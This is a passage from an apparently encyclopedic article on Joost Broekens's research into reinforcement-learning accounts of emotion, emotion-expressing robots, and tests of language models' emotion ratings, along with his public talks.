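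Broekens listed four open problems for the field. The first was how to justify calling a number in a program "fear". The others were the lack of shared test scenarios and uncertainty about how emotion should influence an agent's choices and what benefits to expect. In 2018 he proposed three tests for a label: the label should make theoretical sense, the signal should reproduce general patterns such as fading joy, and the signal should match measured intensities of emotion. He thought his group had met the first two, and he left the third to future work.

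Broekens does not think that learning machines feel anything. In his view they simulate emotions, and "a weather simulation does not create rain." But he argues that any naturally evolved species that can learn from the delayed effects of its actions must have at least a rudimentary form of joy and distress. These two views are hard to reconcile unless feeling requires something besides the TD error. He says that emotion has its basis in a living body, but he doesn't explain why a body would turn the calculation into an experience.

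### Other computer models of emotion

Moerland and colleagues surveyed 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning agents. They found that for nearly twenty years neither machine learning nor emotion modelling had fully covered the topic, and that it had no common framework. Many models derive emotions from homeostasis, the regulation of internal needs such as energy, or from appraisal. Others, including Broekens's, use the agent's rewards and values directly. The robot Maggie uses one such model, in which its fear of a situation is the worst value it has ever associated with that situation. Maggie can remember that something bad happened in a place, but it can't anticipate the danger several steps ahead.

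Broekens has also worked on appraisal models. With Popescu and van Someren, he published GAMYGDALA in 2014, an emotion engine for games that computes emotions from stated goals. A guard whose goal is to protect a village, for example, becomes afraid when an army approaches. The character doesn't have to learn anything, which is convenient for a game designer, but someone has to supply the goals and specify how events affect them. In the survey, Moerland and colleagues make a related criticism of appraisal theories in general, which describe the structure of emotion well but explain little about where the appraisals come from. The TDRL theory is an attempt to fill that gap, but it covers fewer social emotions.

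### A rival theory and later evidence

Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, also use reinforcement learning but don't try to derive every emotion from one signal. They propose three classes of computation, which evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects, and match emotions to particular jobs:

| Job | Emotions |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluating outcomes | pleasure and pain |
| Learning to predict outcomes | happiness and sadness |
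| Guiding one's own actions | frustration and contentment |
| Guiding other people's actions | anger and gratitude |
| Planning to achieve uncertain outcomes | desire and hope |
| Planning to avoid uncertain outcomes | fear and anxiety |

The two theories largely agree about happiness, hope and fear. Both connect happiness to learning what to expect, and hope and fear to uncertain futures. They disagree about pain, which Broekens treats as a source of reward and punishment rather than an emotion. Emanuel and Eldar also treat anger as a distinct emotion, whereas Broekens has to add a theory of responsibility to explain it. His account is simpler, but theirs seems better suited to the variety of emotions people report.

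Experiments with people give Broekens's theory some support. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes work by Rutledge and colleagues, who found that people's happiness during a gambling task rose when outcomes were better than expected and fell when they were worse. A drug that increased dopamine strengthened the effect. But good outcomes are usually also better than expected, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the reward or to the surprise.

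Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, tried to separate the two. Their participants chose between two images, saw what both would have paid, and rated their feelings. The authors then estimated how much of the pattern came from the reward itself, from prediction errors and from comparison with the option not chosen. A higher number means a larger share:

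| Explanation | Study 1 (101 people) | Study 2 (191 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Comparison with the other option | 0.24 | 0.09 |

All three contributed in both studies, but their relative contributions changed greatly. In the first study people rated how they felt in general at that moment, and in the second they rated how the choice or its outcome made them feel. The first study also used a range of payments, while the second used only a win or loss of $2. Parr and colleagues had expected the second study's more direct question to draw attention to the reward.

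This is a problem for the claim that joy is the TD error and not the reward. Prediction errors mattered least for the question in the second study, which is arguably closer to what Broekens means by emotion, since he defines emotions as reactions to events. The effect of the unchosen option fits his theory more easily, because his model of regret includes a similar comparison.

In 2018, Broekens argued that human adults are unsuitable for studying the basis of emotion because they constantly imagine other situations, regulate their feelings and have decades of habits and associations. He wanted reliable ways to measure the intensity of emotions in children and animals instead. He may be right that adults give noisy data, but they are also best able to say how they feel, so the theory is difficult to test without such measures.

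## Studies with people, robots and language models, and public talks

### Measuring feelings with the AffectButton

Well before he proposed the TDRL theory of emotion, Broekens worked on ways to find out what people feel, which testing such a theory requires. In 2013, he and Willem-Paul Brinkman published a journal article on the AffectButton, an on-screen button with a simple face. The face changes as the user moves the pointer over it, and the user clicks when it shows how they feel.

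The program turns the chosen face into three numbers: valence, arousal (how calm or excited the person is) and dominance (how much in control they feel). Dominance helps distinguish emotions such as fear and anger. Both are unpleasant and agitated, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one.

Broekens and Brinkman concluded that people can use the button and that its measurements are reliable (consistent) and valid (they reflect what they should measure). TU Delft offers free versions for Java, HTML5, Python and Android. Others may use or alter it for research and education if they credit its inventors.

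One click interrupts people less than a questionnaire, so researchers can ask for it repeatedly. But users still have to recognise their own feelings in a face, so the button can't provide the measurements of animals and very young children that Broekens later wanted to test his theory.

### Robots that show how their learning is going

People watching a learning robot face a similar problem, because they can't see what it has learned. The robot has to try actions that may not work, and to an observer this exploration looks the same as a mistake. The observer should leave the robot alone if it is exploring but correct it if it is wrong about the task.

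Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, proposed that the robot should show its TD errors on its face. Mohamed Chetouani is a robotics researcher at Sorbonne University. They argued that people already use emotional expressions to follow how a child is learning, so children, elderly people and others who can't program could understand such a robot too. They suggested four expressions:

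| What the robot has calculated | Label | Expression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Things have turned out better than expected | Joy | Joy |
| Things have turned out worse than expected | Distress | Sadness |
| Things may turn out better than expected | Hope | Pleasant surprise |
| Things may turn out worse than expected | Fear | Fear |

Their main example is a new household robot that keeps wandering around the bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room, but it returns and wanders again. If the robot looked joyful in the bedroom, the owner might guess it was learning something. In this version, the robot's program rewards it for becoming less uncertain about its surroundings. It shows distress when the owner pushes it away and fear when the owner keeps pushing, so the owner lets go. When the owner later asks for a drink, the robot estimates a 50% chance of a large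 reward, shows hope and leaves the room.

The same system could help the robot interpret its owner's emotions. Broekens and Chetouani suggested treating anger directed at the robot as a negative TD error, and encouragement as a sign that the robot's current plan is good. The robot would first have to work out whether the emotion was about its behaviour, since the owner might be frowning at a difficult email. It would also have to learn how each person tends to react, because some people get frustrated when a learner keeps failing and others become encouraging.

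This position paper had no experiment of its own. It cited a study by other researchers in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake over a more efficient robot that didn't communicate. That study supports the idea that people like expressive robots, but not the idea that the expressions help them understand what a robot is learning.

Broekens and Chetouani raised several problems themselves. Repeated distress might be clearer if the robot expressed it as frustration. A natural expression takes time to appear and fade, whereas a TD error is a single number at a single moment. If a robot looks afraid, people will probably expect it to avoid the danger, so an expression unrelated to its behaviour could confuse them.

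Another difficulty is that TD errors shrink as the robot's expectations settle, even if it has settled on a poor way of doing the task. A robot that stopped exploring too early could look as calm as one that had learned the task well. The expressions would be most useful while the robot was still learning.

### The 2023 robot experiment

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) tried the idea in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiment, 61 people each helped a humanoid robot learn the meaning of three colours. One version of the robot showed no emotions, another expressed emotions based on its TD errors, and the third expressed them with "matching attribution", which presumably means it also indicated what each emotion was about.

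The authors compared how people taught the robot, how they experienced the session, and how the robot learned. They found minimal differences between the three versions and concluded that such expressions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. Each participant used only one version, so each group had about twenty people if the groups were similar in size. An experiment that small can reliably detect only large differences, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. But the result counts against the hope that people would find the expressions obviously useful.

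Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens proposed three requirements for future experiments:

- The task should be complex enough.
- The robot should have some freedom to act by itself.
- The emotion should tell the user how they could influence what the robot does.

The last requirement probably explains much of the result. A person who knows the right colour can correct the robot without looking at its face. In the household example, by contrast, the owner learns from the robot's distress to stop pushing. But the authors suggested these requirements after seeing their results, so another experiment is needed to find out whether the expressions help when a task meets them.

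### Predicting how users feel

Broekens has also helped use reinforcement learning to predict people's emotions. *Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hilpert and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how a user's emotions develop as they use a computer system. Broekens lists one of its four authors, Jussi Jokinen, as a former visiting postdoc working on appraisal and reinforcement learning.

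Software that recognises emotions usually works from sensor data, such as images of a face. The authors argued that such data isn't enough, because the same data can fit several states of mind. For example, a person staring at a screen may be bored or concentrating.

Their model simulates the user's thinking instead. It relies on computational rationality, the idea that people choose the best actions they can within the limits of their minds and circumstances. Reinforcement learning predicts how valuable each situation is to the simulated user, and the appraisal part derives the user's emotions from these predictions. The model treats emotion as a continuous process rather than a single label, so irritation, for instance, can build up over several failed attempts.

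The authors compared the model with people in experiments and reported that it could predict and explain when happiness, boredom and irritation emerged during an interaction. This partly provides the comparison with human emotions that Broekens had left to future work in 2018. However, it supports his theory only indirectly. The model combines reinforcement learning with appraisal, so its success doesn't show that TD errors are enough by themselves. The three emotions also don't include hope and fear, which his group had studied most closely in simulations.

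### ChatGPT and emotion in text

In 2023 Broekens turned to large language models. In *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models*, Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023) tested what ChatGPT could do with emotions when given only instructions, without examples or extra training. Their co-authors included Suzan Verberne and Aske Plaat from Leiden. They used ChatGPT 3.5 as it was in February and March 2023, a model that is now several generations old.

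They first asked it to rate the valence, arousal and dominance of 120 short descriptions of situations, such as a hurricane tearing the roof off a house. They also gave it 151 emotion words. Earlier studies had collected people's ratings of all these items, which the authors correlated with ChatGPT's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

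| Material | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 situations | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 151 emotion words | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The results for situations were about as good as those of an earlier model that other researchers had trained specifically to rate emotion. That model reached 0.92 for valence and 0.86 for arousal. Single words were harder, probably because they provide less context.

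ChatGPT's ratings of dominance depended heavily on the instructions. In a trial with 20 situations, their correlation with people's ratings was −0.39, so ChatGPT tended to give high ratings where people gave low ones. Broekens and his colleagues suspected that the instructions had not made clear whose control to judge. When they explained that dominance meant how much control the main person felt, the correlation rose to 0.93.

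ChatGPT was much worse at using its own ratings. The authors asked it to match 20 situations to 20 emotion words by finding the closest numbers. For a speaker who had lost their notes in front of an audience, it chose "enjoyment", although the numbers for 17 other words were closer. The authors concluded that it seemed to be matching meanings instead of numbers. That fits some of its answers, but doesn't easily explain "enjoyment".

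It did better when it could pick any two words that suited the situation. In 13 of the 20 cases, an expert on emotion also chose at least one of its words, whereas random choices would produce about four such matches. It also invented nine situations to fit particular combinations of valence, arousal and dominance. For an unpleasant, calm situation with little control, it described a man trudging through the rain, unable to find shelter. The expert classified all nine as intended. But only one expert judged these answers, and another might have chosen different words.

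In the last experiment, the authors gave ChatGPT rules for twelve emotions, based on an appraisal theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins. One rule defined hope as the response to a desirable event that might happen. They then described a student called Anne in twelve situations involving exams, and ChatGPT identified ten of the twelve emotions. It answered "distress" both when Anne failed an exam she had expected to pass and when she failed one she had expected to fail. The intended answers were disappointment and despair.

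These two answers leave out what Anne had expected, but they aren't completely wrong, because the rule for distress also covered any undesirable event that had just happened to her. The score of ten out of twelve is still weak evidence, because the authors wrote the situations themselves, one for each rule, which made the test much tidier than real life.

Rule-based emotion programs have long needed someone to describe each situation in formal terms. Broekens and colleagues thought a language model could produce this description from ordinary conversation, and the rules could then determine the emotion. They summed this up as "Symbolic AI is dead, long live symbolic AI!" This approach would help users of GAMYGDALA, his emotion engine for games, who have to supply these descriptions themselves.

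The paper received an honourable mention at ACII 2023, according to VU Amsterdam's *Social AI Group Paper wins Honorable Mention Award at ACII 2023* (2023). The authors described the work as exploratory and said they didn't know whether their findings would apply to later models.

Researchers have continued to test newer models. In *Quantifying the Affective Gap*, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026) evaluated three leading commercial models, including Claude, on detailed categories of emotion. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent, instead compared a model's estimates with what users said they felt. The correlation was 0.68 for valence and 0.54 for dominance, and arousal was harder to estimate. These results are well below ChatGPT's in 2023, although the tasks were very different. Ratings of a short written scene are averages over many people, while a user's own feelings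 may depend on things they haven't mentioned.

*PAIR* also offers some support for combining language models with appraisal. The average error for valence was 1.68 points with a dictionary of emotion ratings, 1.33 with a language model alone, and 1.20 when the model also used appraisal. Most of the improvement therefore came from the language model.

### Emotion in words and in the voice

Text-to-speech software usually has to set the emotional tone of its speech from the text alone. This matters to companies that make synthetic voices, such as Broekens's company Daisys. Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026) investigated whether the words contain enough information to do this in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited*.

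They used eight language models to estimate the emotion in text: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2 7B and OpenChat 7B. Two audio models, based on the speech systems wav2vec2 and WavLM, estimated the emotion in the voice. The recordings were 162 segments from podcasts, 115 from audiobooks and 148 from TED talks, chosen to cover as wide a range of emotions as possible.

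The authors first repeated the 2023 test with the 120 written situations. All eight models agreed well with people about valence, but the smaller ones varied more on arousal and dominance. They then compared the language models' ratings of the recorded words with the audio models' ratings of the voice. These are the correlations for Llama 3.3 70B, using the wav2vec2 model for the voice:

| Comparison | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
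| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written situations, with people's ratings | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Podcasts, with the voice | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Audiobooks, with the voice | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| TED talks, with the voice | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

So the words gave a fair idea of whether a voice sounded positive or negative, but a poor idea of how excited or dominant it sounded. To test whether the models needed more context, the researchers added the text before each audiobook segment and the text before and after each TED segment. This didn't help consistently. For Llama 3.3 70B, the audiobook correlation for arousal rose from 0.33 to 0.42, but the valence correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

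Lindevelt and colleagues had no human emotion ratings for the audiobooks and TED talks, so they had to treat the audio model's estimates as correct. The two audio models agreed closely, but both had learned from the same collection of podcasts and could share its biases. The podcast results are more reliable because people had rated those recordings. Llama 3.3 70B's correlations with the human ratings were also low, at 0.30 for arousal and 0.04 for dominance.

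The result for arousal makes sense, since a person can say the same sentence calmly or excitedly. The result for dominance is less clear. The language models were told to rate how much control the main person in the situation felt, while the audio models rated how dominant the speaker sounded. In an audiobook these are often different people. A narrator can describe a helpless character in a firm voice, and the two ratings would then differ even if both were right.

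Lindevelt and colleagues concluded that text alone is insufficient for emotional synthetic speech. Their results show that a general rating of the text's emotion isn't enough. But they didn't have the models predict how a good narrator would read each sentence. A system trained to predict this might do better, and they called for such systems, as well as for better ways to control the emotion in synthetic speech.

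### Public talks and interviews

Broekens has spoken to the public about emotional machines since at least 2007, when Leiden's university newspaper interviewed him for an article called "Blije robots" ("Happy robots"). He lists two dozen television, radio and print items from 2007 to 2018. Several from 2011 concern a national research project on emotion recognition, which the Dutch broadcasters VPRO and NTR ran with the public's help. In 2019 he was an invited speaker at a workshop on consciousness and AI in Amsterdam.

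After his presidency of the international society ended in 2023, Broekens gave a talk called *Simulating Emotions* at Umeå University in Sweden. He proposed that joy, distress, hope and regret all come from evaluating changes in well-being. According to the abstract, the talk would explore what this means for humans, animals and artificial intelligence, but the abstract contains no claim that machines have feelings.

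In his published work, Broekens is cautious about attributing emotions to machines. Besides making his 2018 comparison with simulated weather, he wrote with Chetouani that labels such as joy and fear refer to particular calculations and "should not be taken literally". They put "robot feeling" in quotation marks and suggested that it might differ from what a robot expresses.

He has been more willing to say that machines understand emotion, at least in a limited sense. The 2023 paper credits ChatGPT with "moderate understanding of affective dimensions and emotion words". This claim is about its performance on the tests, not whether it can share or fully grasp a person's feelings. In their ethics statement, the authors acknowledged that the work could strongly influence public beliefs about the psychological abilities of language models.

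He was also due to discuss this subject at a free Science Café evening. Visit Leiden's announcement, *Does ChatGPT understand your emotions?*, lists common criticisms of chatbots, including that they only repeat what they have read and can't understand feelings because they aren't alive. He and the audience would discuss these criticisms and whether comfort from an AI is worth having. The announcement doesn't say which criticisms he accepts.

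He has appeared twice on his institute's podcast, *Computers don't byte*. Leiden University's *Robots & Emotions, are we moving from AI to EI?* describes an episode about whether robots can feel joy or guilt. It also covers the EU AI Act, which bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. In a later episode, he and Thomas Moerland discussed whether AI is a bubble and how to keep powerful systems safe. LIACS's *AI, revolution or bubble?* also raises the question of whether the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people can't tell it from a human, is outdated. The institute's descriptions give the episodes' topics but not his answers, and he doesn't appear to have published a position on AI risk, alignment or regulation.
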